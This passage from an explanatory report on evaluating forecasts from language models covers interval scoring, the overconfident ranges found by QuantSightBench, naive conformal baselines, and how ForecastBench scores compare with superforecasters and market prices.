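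Chatfield (1998) observed in *Prediction Intervals* that ranges from fitted models tend to be too narrow, because the models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to past data suggests.

### Scoring a range

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. A forecaster's 90% ranges should have 90% coverage. If they have only 70%, the forecaster is overconfident. But a forecaster can reach 90% coverage with ranges that are useless for planning, by giving an extremely wide range on nine questions out of ten and an extremely narrow one on the tenth.

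The pinball loss avoids this by scoring each end of the range as a quantile, a value that the outcome should stay below with a given probability. A 90% range runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. If q is the forecast of the quantile with probability τ and y is the outcome, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

The upper end of the hospital's range is q = 111, with τ = 0.95. The loss is 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 if 118 patients arrive and 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 if 104 arrive. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome is below q and reduces it by τ per unit when the outcome is above q. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the outcome is below q with probability τ, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the quantile they believe. At τ = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

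The pinball loss can also measure the cost of a planning decision. If a missing bed costs 19 times as much as an empty one, the pinball loss at τ = 0.95 is proportional to the cost of having too many or too few beds, and the 95% quantile of demand is the number of beds that minimises the expected cost.

For a 90% range, the interval score, also called the Winkler score, is the sum of the losses at the two ends multiplied by 20. This equals the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The range of 89 to 111 scores 22 if it contains the outcome, and 22 + 20 × 2 = 62 if 113 patients arrive.

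### Language models' ranges on questions from the news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether language models give calibrated ranges. An automated pipeline used news articles to write 1,000 questions with numerical answers, which became known between September 2025 and January 2026. All 11 models had knowledge cutoffs before September 2025. The questions cover business, politics, transport, sport and other fields. One asks for the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, which was 117.6 million ounces.

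Each model gave a 90% range in three settings. In the first it saw only the question, and in the second it also saw some background information. In the third it could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025, with no limit on the number of searches. The table shows the coverage with search for eight of the models. The last column is a rough estimate of the ranges' width relative to the width needed for 90% coverage, assuming normally distributed errors and correctly centred ranges.

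| Model, with search | Coverage of 90% ranges | Width as a share of the width needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 76% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 60% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 54% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 53% |

None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a coverage figure by one or two points, which could explain the order of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 but not the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since the test may be less overconfident.

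Some of the questions look too easy to count as forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that a model could answer by recall, but two of their three printed examples seem to be of this kind. One asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide by 2035, which governments settled in November 2024. The other asks for the confirmed deaths in an Air India crash in June 2025, two months before the search archive ends. If many questions are like these, coverage on real forecasts would be lower still.

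Search helped the weaker open-weight models most, but it lowered coverage for some stronger models. GPT-5.1 covered 76% to 78% of outcomes with background information alone, depending on how much reasoning it did, and 74.6% with search. Claude Sonnet 4.5's coverage fell from 70–73% to 68.0%. Reading several relevant articles may make a model more confident than the articles justify, though the paper does not test this. When the prompt did not specify 90%, the ranges narrowed, and GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%.

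### Large numbers and wild misses

Coverage fell steadily as the true answer grew. For answers between 1 and 10, most models covered more than 80% of outcomes. For answers above 100,000, most covered less than 65%, and several covered less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that a poor sense of scale is a main weakness.

Part of the decline may come from grouping the questions by their true answers, which nobody knew in advance. If a model gives a range of 50,000 to 90,000 and the answer is 150,000, the miss counts against the group above 100,000, although the model forecast a smaller number. The questions also differ in kind, since small answers are often counts with few plausible values.

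The benchmark applies the interval score to the logarithms of the numbers, so that an error by a factor of two counts the same for hundreds as for billions. A few wild misses can greatly raise the average score. With natural logarithms, a range whose upper end is double its lower end scores only 0.7 if it contains the outcome, but answering in thousands instead of millions adds about 20 × 6.9 = 138. Five such errors in 100 questions would add 6.9 to the average, and GPT-5.4's average was 7.3. Unit errors could explain much of the poor scoring on large quantities, and a planner can catch them more easily than a bad forecast.

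All of the models tended to give wider ranges on questions where the middle of the range was further from the truth, but they didn't widen the ranges enough.

### The last value and its past errors

QuantSightBench has no naive baseline, and many of its questions would not allow one, because a one-off event has no past changes from which to estimate a range. For ordinary series, Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, argues that researchers should always report one. The method he proposes needs neither training nor a normal distribution:

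1. Take the last observed value as the centre.
2. List the sizes of the n past one-step changes, ignoring their signs, from smallest to largest.
3. For a 95% range, take the change at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, and go that far either side of the centre.

This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which sets the width of a range from errors on earlier data. If the next change is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering by size, it lands within the range at least 95% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. A 95% range needs a list of at least 19 changes. The shop in the earlier example has only four (1, 4, 4 and 5 units), just enough for an 80% range of 112 ± 5. In real series, changes of similar size tend to cluster, so the guarantee does not strictly hold, and Manokhin measures how often the ranges contain the actual value instead of assuming it.

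He tested the method on 2,217 series from nine public sources, measured at intervals from one minute to one day. For 300 steps, each method forecast the next value, then received the actual value before forecasting again. He compared the last-value range with 19 other methods on the interval score.

| Competing method | Series on which the last-value range scored better |
|---|---|
| Naive range from the spread of past values | 90% |
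| CSP, a recent method built on seasonal patterns | 71% |
| Naive range from past changes | 49% |
| Quantile regression, trained with the pinball loss | 48% |
| SPCI, which adapts as the errors change | 24% |

The last-value range had an average coverage of 91%, below its 95% target, but no competitor's was higher. Most of the methods that clearly beat it adjust to changing conditions. SPCI was the strongest, and the last-value range's interval score was typically 29% higher (worse) than SPCI's.

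In the third row, a naive range that already used past changes did just as well, so the conformal adjustment added little. The strength comes from centring the range on the last value and setting its width by how far the series usually moves.

These results are for one-step-ahead forecasts on long series, each with more than 1,100 observations. Almost half of the series record road traffic, and none are monthly or quarterly. The results may not apply to a planner with five years of monthly sales.

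The ranges become too narrow further ahead because Manokhin keeps the width the same at every horizon instead of multiplying it by √h. On a random walk, a 90% range with the one-step width contains the outcome only 54% of the time at five steps. In his test on four hourly datasets, coverage fell from 99% at one hour to 64% within the day. Some of that drop occurs because the last value doesn't account for the daily cycle. A seasonal version of the range did better from two or three hours ahead.

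In Manokhin's tests on six datasets with horizons of 24 hours or 30 days, the last-value range ranked last of eight methods in accuracy. DeepNPTS, the only neural forecaster in the study, was trained on numeric series and ranked fourth. However, its 95% ranges covered only 66% of outcomes, compared with 76% for the last-value range and 85% for the seasonal version. Manokhin did not test any prompted language models or time-series foundation models.

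### The missing comparison

A planner would want to know whether a language model's 90% range beats the naive range on the same series. There seems to be no published study that scores both. Several come close:

| Study | Ranges from a language model | Naive range |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Yes | No |
| Manokhin | No | Yes |
| Makkuni and Joshi | No | No, only a no-change forecast |
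| Chae and colleagues | Yes | No |

In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) gave a model eight weeks of Covid-19 hospitalisations in each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and asked for the next week's number. The model did not consistently beat simple baselines such as the no-change forecast, and it gave no range that the hospitals could plan around.

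*Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (Chae, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives ranges for weekly cases of hand, foot and mouth disease in Hong Kong and the Chinese city of Lishui. Its 90% ranges covered 85% to 100% of outcomes, far better than the language models in QuantSightBench. But their width comes largely from a naive ingredient, the typical size of recent weekly changes. A formula multiplies this by the forecast, and the language model can only increase the result by a factor between one and two. The time-series foundation models Chronos and Moirai did better on both datasets on a score that combines coverage and width. The study does not include a naive range built from the same weekly changes, which would show what the language model adds.

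Language models can also produce ranges without being asked for them. LLMTime's repeated runs give a spread of possible futures, although with 20 runs a 90% range depends on the one or two most extreme runs. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) avoids the repeated runs by training small networks to estimate a model's forecast quantiles directly from its internal activity. These quantiles describe the answers the model would have given, which may still be overconfident.

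Epidemic forecasters already run the kind of test that is missing. In the FluSight challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teams submit ranges for hospital admissions every week before the figures exist, and the organisers compare them with a constant baseline. The baseline is hard to beat. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) reports an average interval-based score of 22.3 for a naive forecast of flu admissions, 30 for a statistical curve-fitting model and 19.6 for a combination of many teams' models, where lower is better. A prompted language model could be tested on the same terms. There are also plans to add questions about quantiles to ForecastBench, a live benchmark of yes-or-no questions.

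Until somebody runs such a test, we can estimate the effect of overconfidence by assuming that errors are normally distributed and that the naive range covers exactly 90% of outcomes. A forecaster whose 90% ranges cover only 75% of outcomes, like GPT-5.4's, needs errors about 14% smaller than the naive rule's to match its interval score. With 61.5% coverage, like DeepSeek v3.2's, the errors must be about 31% smaller. When given only past values in *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, GPT-5.6 Sol made errors only about 5% smaller than those of the seasonal naive forecast. If its ranges were as overconfident as GPT-5.4's were on news questions, a planner would do better with the naive range.

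## Yes-or-no questions made from time series

A yes-or-no question made from a time series is only about which way the series will move, such as whether a Treasury rate will be higher in 90 days. The forecaster gives one probability, and anyone can check the answer then. Most of the live evidence on language models and time series has this form and comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that has collected forecasts from language models and people since 2024.

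### How ForecastBench makes its questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automatically generates questions by filling fixed templates with series from five public databases. These dataset questions make up half of the benchmark's score, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms make up the other half. The examples below are from *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026).

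| Database | Series | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Conflict and protest events | Will the Philippines have more riots in the 30 days before the date than in an average 30 days of the past year? |
| DBnomics | Daily temperature at French weather stations | Will Mont-de-Marsan be warmer on the date than today? |
| FRED | US economic and financial data | Will the six-month Treasury bill rate be higher than today? |
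| Wikipedia | Vaccines, chess ratings, swimming records | Will Summer McIntosh still hold the 400m medley record? |
| Yahoo Finance | Share prices | Will Campbell's shares close higher than today? |

A new round appears every two weeks, now with 250 dataset questions. Teams give a probability for each question at each of eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. They get the questions 24 hours before the deadline, when no outcome exists yet, so look-ahead leakage is impossible. If a model skips a dataset question, the system enters 50% for it.

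The prompt usually gives the series' current value, but the threshold is the value on the deadline, about ten days later. In the October 2025 question about Mont-de-Marsan, the prompt gave 14.4°C and the threshold was 11.7°C. A model that does not look up the latest figure is therefore forecasting against the wrong threshold.

### The naive rules as probabilities

Take the random walk from the first section, with a drift of m per step and normally distributed shocks of standard deviation s. The chance that it is higher after h steps is

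Φ(m√h / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The no-change forecast sets the drift to zero and gives 50% at every horizon. With m = 1, s = 3 and h = 5, the true chance is 77%.

The mean-drift forecast, which estimates m from T past changes, becomes

Φ(a√h / (s√(1 + h/T)))

where a is the average past change. The last-change forecast is the same formula with T = 1 and the latest change as a. Averaging over the possible histories, and treating s as known, gives these expected Brier scores for the example:

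| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Last-change | 0.282 |
| No-change (always 50%) | 0.250 |
| Mean-drift, 25 past changes | 0.193 |
| True probability (77%) | 0.176 |

The last-change forecast does worse than always saying 50%, because it turns a single noisy change into a confident answer.

The no-change forecast gives a firm answer to questions from several ForecastBench templates that are not about whether a value will rise above today's. If nothing changes, Summer McIntosh still holds the record and a disease without a vaccine still has none. These questions have a large effect on the scores.

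### The Brier Index and the difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench reports accuracy on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √Brier)

where Brier is the average score over all questions. A perfect forecaster gets 100, always answering 50% gets 50, and a forecaster who is always certain and wrong gets 0. An index of 70 does not mean that 70% of the answers were right. It is the score of someone who gives 70% to every event that happens and 30% to every event that does not.

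The index has a small flaw that Kučinskas and colleagues first missed and then corrected. On a single question, it depends on the absolute error, so a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely gets a better expected score by saying 100%. This incentive fades as the number of questions grows, and with ten independent questions the forecast with the best expected score is already close to what the forecaster believes.

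On this scale, the best possible score for share prices is barely above 50 at horizons of up to 90 days. The table is calculated for a share that gains 0.03% on an average trading day, with a standard deviation of 1%, and a forecaster who knows both figures.

| Horizon | Chance that the share is higher | Best expected Brier score | As a Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 53% | 0.249 | 50.1 |
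| 30 days | 55% | 0.247 | 50.3 |
| 90 days | 59% | 0.241 | 50.9 |
| 1 year | 68% | 0.217 | 53.5 |
| 10 years | 93% | 0.062 | 75.2 |

Forecasters who enter in different months face different questions, and some rounds are easier than others. The difficulty adjustment subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score and adds back the average difficulty. If a question's difficulty is 0.30 and the average is 0.17, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.07. For dataset questions, the difficulty estimates come from a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster's effect, a question's effect and noise.

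Scores vary far more between questions than between forecasters. When Murphy compared 12 versions of one forecasting system on 400 questions, the choice of question accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and the choice of version for 2.7%. Without an adjustment for this, or a comparison on identical questions, luck in which questions a forecaster gets can easily outweigh a real difference in skill.

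### A baseline with no language model

Murphy, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, compared several systems with a baseline that uses no language model. He drew 100 dataset questions and 100 market questions from each of two ForecastBench rounds, with deadlines on 26 October and 9 November 2025. Some questions occur in both rounds, so the 400 cases contain 355 distinct questions. By April 2026, 591 outcomes were known for the 200 dataset cases, at horizons of 7, 30 and 90 days.

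The baseline answers each dataset question with the past base rate for its type, and each market question with the market price. The last column of the table shows what happened in the sample, and appears to count one date per question.

| Question type | Baseline's answer | Ended in yes |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED: more than ten times the usual count | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| ACLED: more than the usual count | 23% | 5 of 20 |
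| Wikipedia: new vaccine | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Wikipedia: chess rating up by at least 1% | 1% | 0 of 10 |
| Wikipedia: chess ranking as high or higher | 68% | 4 of 5 |
| Wikipedia: swimming record still stands | 99% | 5 of 5 |
| FRED: higher than today | 42% | 23 of 40 |
| Yahoo Finance: higher than today | 58% | 13 of 40 |
| DBnomics: warmer than today | 56% | 35 of 40 |

The baseline had a Brier Index of 58.3 on dataset questions. According to Murphy's text, the base rates use only earlier data, but according to a caption, they use all ForecastBench questions. If the caption is right, the baseline benefited slightly from later data.

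A no-change rule would have done about as well. "Nothing changes" was the right answer to 59 of the 60 ten-times, vaccine, chess and swimming questions. The exception was a question about the chess player Wesley So, whose ranking rose and then fell. If every question has the same number of dates, a forecaster who is certain and right on 60 of 200 questions and says 50% on the other 140 has an average Brier score of 0.175, which is an index of 58.2. So roughly 8 of the index points above 50 on this set come from questions where the status quo is almost sure to last.

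### What the systems added

Murphy's system, BLF, is an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can search the web and fetch data for up to ten steps. After each step it rewrites a short summary containing a probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. BLF combines the forecasts from five independent runs into one. The comparison also covers Cassi AI's agent Cassi, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B, which were among the best search-based entries on the leaderboard in April 2026.

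The table gives each system's difference from the baseline on dataset questions, in Brier Index points, using the same outcomes for both.

| | October round | November round | Both | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's own index | 56.7 | 59.9 | 58.3 | |
| BLF | +5.7 | +3.2 | +4.5 | p < 0.001 |
| Cassi | +5.1 | −2.5 | +1.3 | Not significant |
| Grok 4.20 | +4.7 | No entry | +4.7 | p < 0.001 |
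| Foresight-32B | No entry | −2.3 | −2.3 | Not significant |

Grok 4.20 looks far better than Foresight-32B here, but Grok entered only the October round and Foresight only the November one. Cassi entered both, and its results match Grok's in October and Foresight's in November. Much of the gap between Grok and Foresight may therefore come from differences between the two fortnights. The baseline happened to fit October badly, because only four of the 20 sampled shares rose, against a base rate of 58%, and 19 of the 20 weather stations were warmer, against a base rate of 56%.

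BLF beat the baseline in both rounds, but it had two advantages. The other systems entered their forecasts live, while BLF ran months later as a back-test. Murphy filtered its search results by date, but a second model still flagged later information in 1.5% of the results it checked. The flagged results involved 14 of the 200 October questions. BLF's probabilities also went through a correction fitted on the other forecasts in the sample, which could include forecasts for the same question at another date. Both advantages are probably small.

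The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence. They assume that the 591 outcomes are independent, but each question supplies about three of them and many questions depend on the same events.

When the market questions count for half, BLF is the only system that significantly beats the baseline overall.

### Temperatures without a language model

BLF does not use its language model for temperatures. Murphy found that the model struggled with the raw daily figures, so a simple statistical rule answers the DBnomics questions directly. For each target date, the rule collects the temperatures within ten days of that calendar date in all earlier years, about 270 values, and counts how many exceed today's. With c of n values above the threshold, the forecast is

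(c + 1) / (n + 2)

If 27 of 270 past days around 24 January were warmer than 11.7°C in Mont-de-Marsan, the chance that 24 January will be warmer than that is 28/272, or about 10%. This is the seasonal naive forecast, averaged over about 14 years and written as a probability.

The rule alone scored 59.1 on these questions, compared with 50.0 for always forecasting 50% and 51.0 for Cassi. Within BLF, after the correction, it scored 60.8. DBnomics supplied 119 of the 591 outcomes, and BLF's Brier score on them was 0.154, compared with Cassi's 0.240. This gap accounts for about 70% of BLF's lead over Cassi on all dataset questions and, if about half of the temperature outcomes were a yes, nearly 60% of its lead over the baseline. Much of the best result for a language model agent in this study therefore comes from a seasonal rule simple enough to compute in a spreadsheet.

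For FRED and share prices, the language model makes the forecast, but a tool gives it the data and a statistical estimate. The tool fits a straight line to the last 30 values for FRED or the last 60 for shares, calculates the probability the line implies, and moves it towards 50%. For shares it keeps a tenth of the distance from 50%, so a probability of 77% becomes 52.7%. For FRED it keeps half. Where earlier years are available, it then averages the result with a seasonal estimate like the one for temperatures.

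BLF scored 49.6 on share prices and 53.2 on FRED, and the other systems were also at chance on shares. These two sources most directly test whether a language model can predict which way a number will go. The score on shares doesn't show a lack of skill, because 50 is close to the best possible score at horizons of up to 90 days. FRED should leave more room to beat chance, since Murphy judged that about eight of the 36 FRED series in the sample had strong trends, though 18 were effectively random walks. BLF scored 83.0 on Wikipedia questions, where the no-change answer is almost always right.

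The agent's more elaborate parts added little on dataset questions. The running summary raised the Gemini 3.1 Pro version's score by 0.7 points from 61.5. The version built on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.4 without the summary and gained nothing from it. A version that answered immediately, with no search or data, scored 70.6 over both kinds of question when its prompt contained the base rates and market prices. The baseline scored 69.9 by repeating those numbers.

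The first ForecastBench results had already suggested this. In Karger and colleagues' test on 200 questions from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best language model overall, had a Brier score of 0.138 on dataset questions, whether or not the prompt gave the series' recent value. The model seems to have relied mainly on the type of question rather than the series' current level. News articles did not improve its forecasts either.

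### Parity with superforecasters

For the first round, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 500 members of the public. On dataset questions, the superforecasters scored 0.118, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.138, and the public scored 0.153.

Language models then caught up with superforecasters at about the expected speed. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues measured an improvement of 0.020 Brier points a year on dataset questions and projected parity in June 2026, with a confidence interval from November 2025 to April 2027. On the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, superforecasters still led on dataset questions with an adjusted index of 63.9, ahead of Grok 4.20 at 61.8 and Cassi at 61.5. The institute that runs the benchmark reports that models reached parity in May 2026.

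The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, extends the finding to the whole benchmark. The best system, again from Cassi, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41 for the hypothesis that they are equally accurate), as were entries from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). On a preliminary leaderboard that scores only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, and three from the company Torchcast held the top places. The institute noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the results are more consistent with parity than with superiority.

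A large p-value means only that the data don't show a clear difference between two forecasters, which happens easily when the sample is small or noisy. The overall score is especially noisy because it gives equal weight to samples of very different sizes. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scoring code, the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

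Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024. People and machines have answered different questions since then, and only the difficulty adjustment links their scores. Bastani and colleagues had acknowledged the same problem for GPT-4.5, which shares no questions with the superforecasters. Comparing them relies on other models that answered both early and late questions.

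Such a chain works only if a hard question is harder by the same amount for every forecaster. The two rounds in the table above cast doubt on this, since Cassi beat the base rates by 5.1 points in one and lost to them by 2.5 in the next. The institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment added that developers now know the templates and data sources, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. It also objected that the superforecasters had too little time and did not work in teams. The objection about teams is only half right, because Karger and colleagues moved the participants into a group stage about halfway through the nine days, where they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. But each question had only eight forecasts on average, and Good Judgment normally uses at least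 16.

The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the age of the human forecasts is still a real weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round and updated dataset questions for autumn 2026, but no results from that round seem to have appeared by early December.

A model that matches superforecasters does not necessarily beat a naive rule by a wide margin. On the adjusted scale, superforecasters scored 63.9, less than six points above the 58.3 that Murphy's baseline, a table of nine base rates, scored on its two rounds. That gap is smaller than the one between Murphy's baseline and always answering 50%.

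No rule-based entry seems to have a published score on dataset questions. The only trace of one is an issue label, "naive forecaster", which Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists for the benchmark's code repository. The benchmark's own stand-in for missing forecasts scores exactly 50 by construction. Leaderboard readers can therefore compare a model with superforecasters, but not with the no-change or mean-drift forecast.

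### What a high score measures

A system can earn a high score on dataset questions by learning how a few templates usually turn out. In Murphy's sample, all 40 Wikipedia questions came from three articles, the 40 conflict questions from two templates and the 40 weather questions from 29 French stations. A developer who has watched several rounds, or a model trained on past questions, can learn that vaccines do not appear within 90 days and that conflicts seldom exceed their yearly average. This knowledge is real and helps on ForecastBench, but it is little evidence of how well the same system would forecast a company's orders, for which nobody has a table of past answers.

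The number of questions also overstates the amount of evidence. Temperatures at the French stations have an average correlation of 0.93 with each other, partly because they share the seasons. If the yes-or-no answers for 20 stations have a correlation of only 0.5, they contain as much information as

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9

independent questions. Shares are linked in the same way through the whole market, and interest rates through the central bank.

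Linked outcomes can also put a reckless forecaster at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose 20 stations always move together and the true chance of warmer weather is 60%. An honest forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a reckless one who says 100%. But in 60% of rounds, the reckless forecaster scores a perfect 0 and the honest one scores 0.16. With enough entrants, someone who gambled this way and won is likely to rank first for a while.

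Averaging over many rounds removes the advantage. This is one reason to trust the main leaderboard, which lists a system 50 days after its first entry, more than the preliminary one, which lists it after about ten days. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By 13 April only one still did, according to Good Judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its own analysis found these early rankings stable on the whole.

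Longer horizons would be a harder and fairer test of the naive rules. Most outcomes resolved so far are for dates within a few months, when a small drift hardly affects the probability. For the share in the earlier table, the chance of a higher price grows from 53% after a week to about 80% after three years, so a forecaster who knows the drift could clearly beat the no-change forecast. The benchmark's first three-year outcomes are due in July 2027.

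## Questions with a market price: does the model add anything to it?

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract costs 70 cents, its price implies that the event has about a 70% chance of happening. ForecastBench takes its market questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold, and from Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where the crowd's combined estimate serves as the price. Unlike a dataset question, a market question comes with a probability based on many people's forecasts.

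### Repeating the price

The market price is a time series that ends at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not. The no-change forecast of that final value is the current price. In an efficient market, this is also the best forecast possible from public information, because traders would already have bid up a 70-cent contract if they knew it was worth 75 cents.

Let p be the price, let p + d be the true probability given everything the forecaster knows, and let the forecaster say p + m. The forecaster's expected Brier score minus the price's is then

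(m − d)² − d² = m² − 2md

If the price is right, d is zero and any move away from it adds m² to the expected squared error. If the price is wrong, the forecaster reduces the error only by moving in the right direction and by less than 2d. The largest possible reduction is d², from moving by exactly d. The same reasoning applies to forecasts that depart from a consensus of economists, and to the models' share-price forecasts in LEAF, which were less accurate than the last price.

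The possible gains are small. If the price is 70% and the true probability is 75%, a forecaster who says 75% beats the price by only 0.0025 in Brier score on average. Luck changes the score difference on a single question by far more than that, so even this perfect forecaster would need about 2,350 independent questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead.

Market prices are not perfectly efficient, so a model has some room to beat them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some important areas. ForecastBench leaves less room than one might expect, because about half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points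 of 0% or 100%.

### What a price-copier scores on ForecastBench

*The copier line*, an August 2026 post signed "Dominus" (apparently a pseudonym), calculates what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by repeating the market price. It uses 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions.

On market questions, ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment uses the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due as the question's difficulty. What remains after the subtraction is the average difference between the forecaster's squared error and the price's. The average difficulty that is added back, C, was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026, so the Brier Index is

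100 × (1 − √(C + average difference))

A forecaster who submitted the due-date price would have an average difference of zero and score 72.26. The price in the prompt is ten days older, because the organisers record it when they build the question set. On the 3,175 resolved questions with both prices, the older price has a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Using this difference of 0.0076 in the formula gives a score of 70.93 for repeating the price in the prompt.

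The table puts other forecasters on the same scale. The differences for the two baseline rows are worked back from their index scores.

| | Average difference from the due-date price | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's entry of 10 May 2026 | −0.022 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Price in the prompt | +0.008 | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the price | +0.025 | 68.1 |
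| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | +0.158 | 51.5 |

Dominus tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times. Before correcting for multiple tests, 437 entries were significantly worse than the price and two were significantly better. Luck alone would make about two of the 90 entries that weren't significantly worse appear better, even if none had a real advantage. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none were better.

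The post says these 442 did worse than the price they were given, but the test uses the due-date price, which is newer and more accurate. Given enough questions, an entry that repeated the price in its prompt would therefore also count as significantly worse. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 failed to beat the older price, which scored 70.93, and 239 failed to beat the newer one, which scored 72.26, so 35 beat only the older price. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it scores against the newer price because entrants can use tools to look up the latest information.

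The institute's publications support parts of this reconstruction. The index formula matches the one the institute published, and Dominus's method gives the superforecasters a score of 75.58, compared with 75.6 on the leaderboard. The evidence that the benchmark uses the due-date price as the reference comes from its public code and from the institute's reply, as Dominus reports it. The institute's July post on parity does not describe that rule.

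The index also changes when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts all date from July 2024. C had risen by 37% because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market. The score for submitting the due-date price also fell, from 76.31 to 72.26, so an index of 75 was worse than the price's score in April but better in August.

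### The two entries ahead of the price

Only the top two entries in the table pass the uncorrected test. Cassi's average squared error was 0.0220 lower than the due-date price's (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median's was 0.0173 lower (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). On their 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 against the price's 0.1003, a skill score of 0.17.

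Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi need no correction because other people had already singled them out. That holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. The argument is weaker for Cassi, which the institute highlighted in July because it already ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Cassi was therefore selected and tested on much the same outcomes.

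Both leads are also larger than one would expect. The average gain on a question cannot exceed d², so a lead of 0.0173 requires due-date prices to be wrong by about 13 percentage points (root mean square), and Cassi's lead requires about 15. Some thinly traded questions may be that badly priced, but errors this large are unlikely in a set where half the prices are near 0 or 1. Luck probably explains part of both leads.

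### Showing a model the price

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Across 30 such comparisons, adding the price raised the score by a median of 15.66 index points, and the score improved in 29. Without the price, the models scored about as well as a forecaster who always says 50%. With it they scored 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so their adjustments to the price made the forecasts worse on average.

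The benefit of giving models the market price varies a lot between samples. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a preprint dated June 2026, covers 17 models in the July 2024 round. Seeing the price moved all 17 models' forecasts closer to the market and improved their Brier scores, but the median improvement was only 0.033. The baseline models' gain in Dominus's data corresponds to about 0.13.

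The preprint also shows how much the price affects rankings. In that round, the price had a Brier score of 0.069 and beat all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The best combination was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, at 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 had the price in their prompts. A reader who saw a ranking of only the models would think that GPT-4o was the best forecaster available, so the ranking needs an entry for the price. Subtracting the price's score from each model's score would not change the order, because the same number is subtracted from every score when all the models answer the same questions.

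Many entries' forecasts closely follow the market price. Of the 531 sets of forecasts that Dominus checked, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. These similarities don't prove that the models copy the price, since a model could reach the same number from the news.

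Murphy reports that the leading systems Cassi, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B all receive the market price in their prompts for market questions. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

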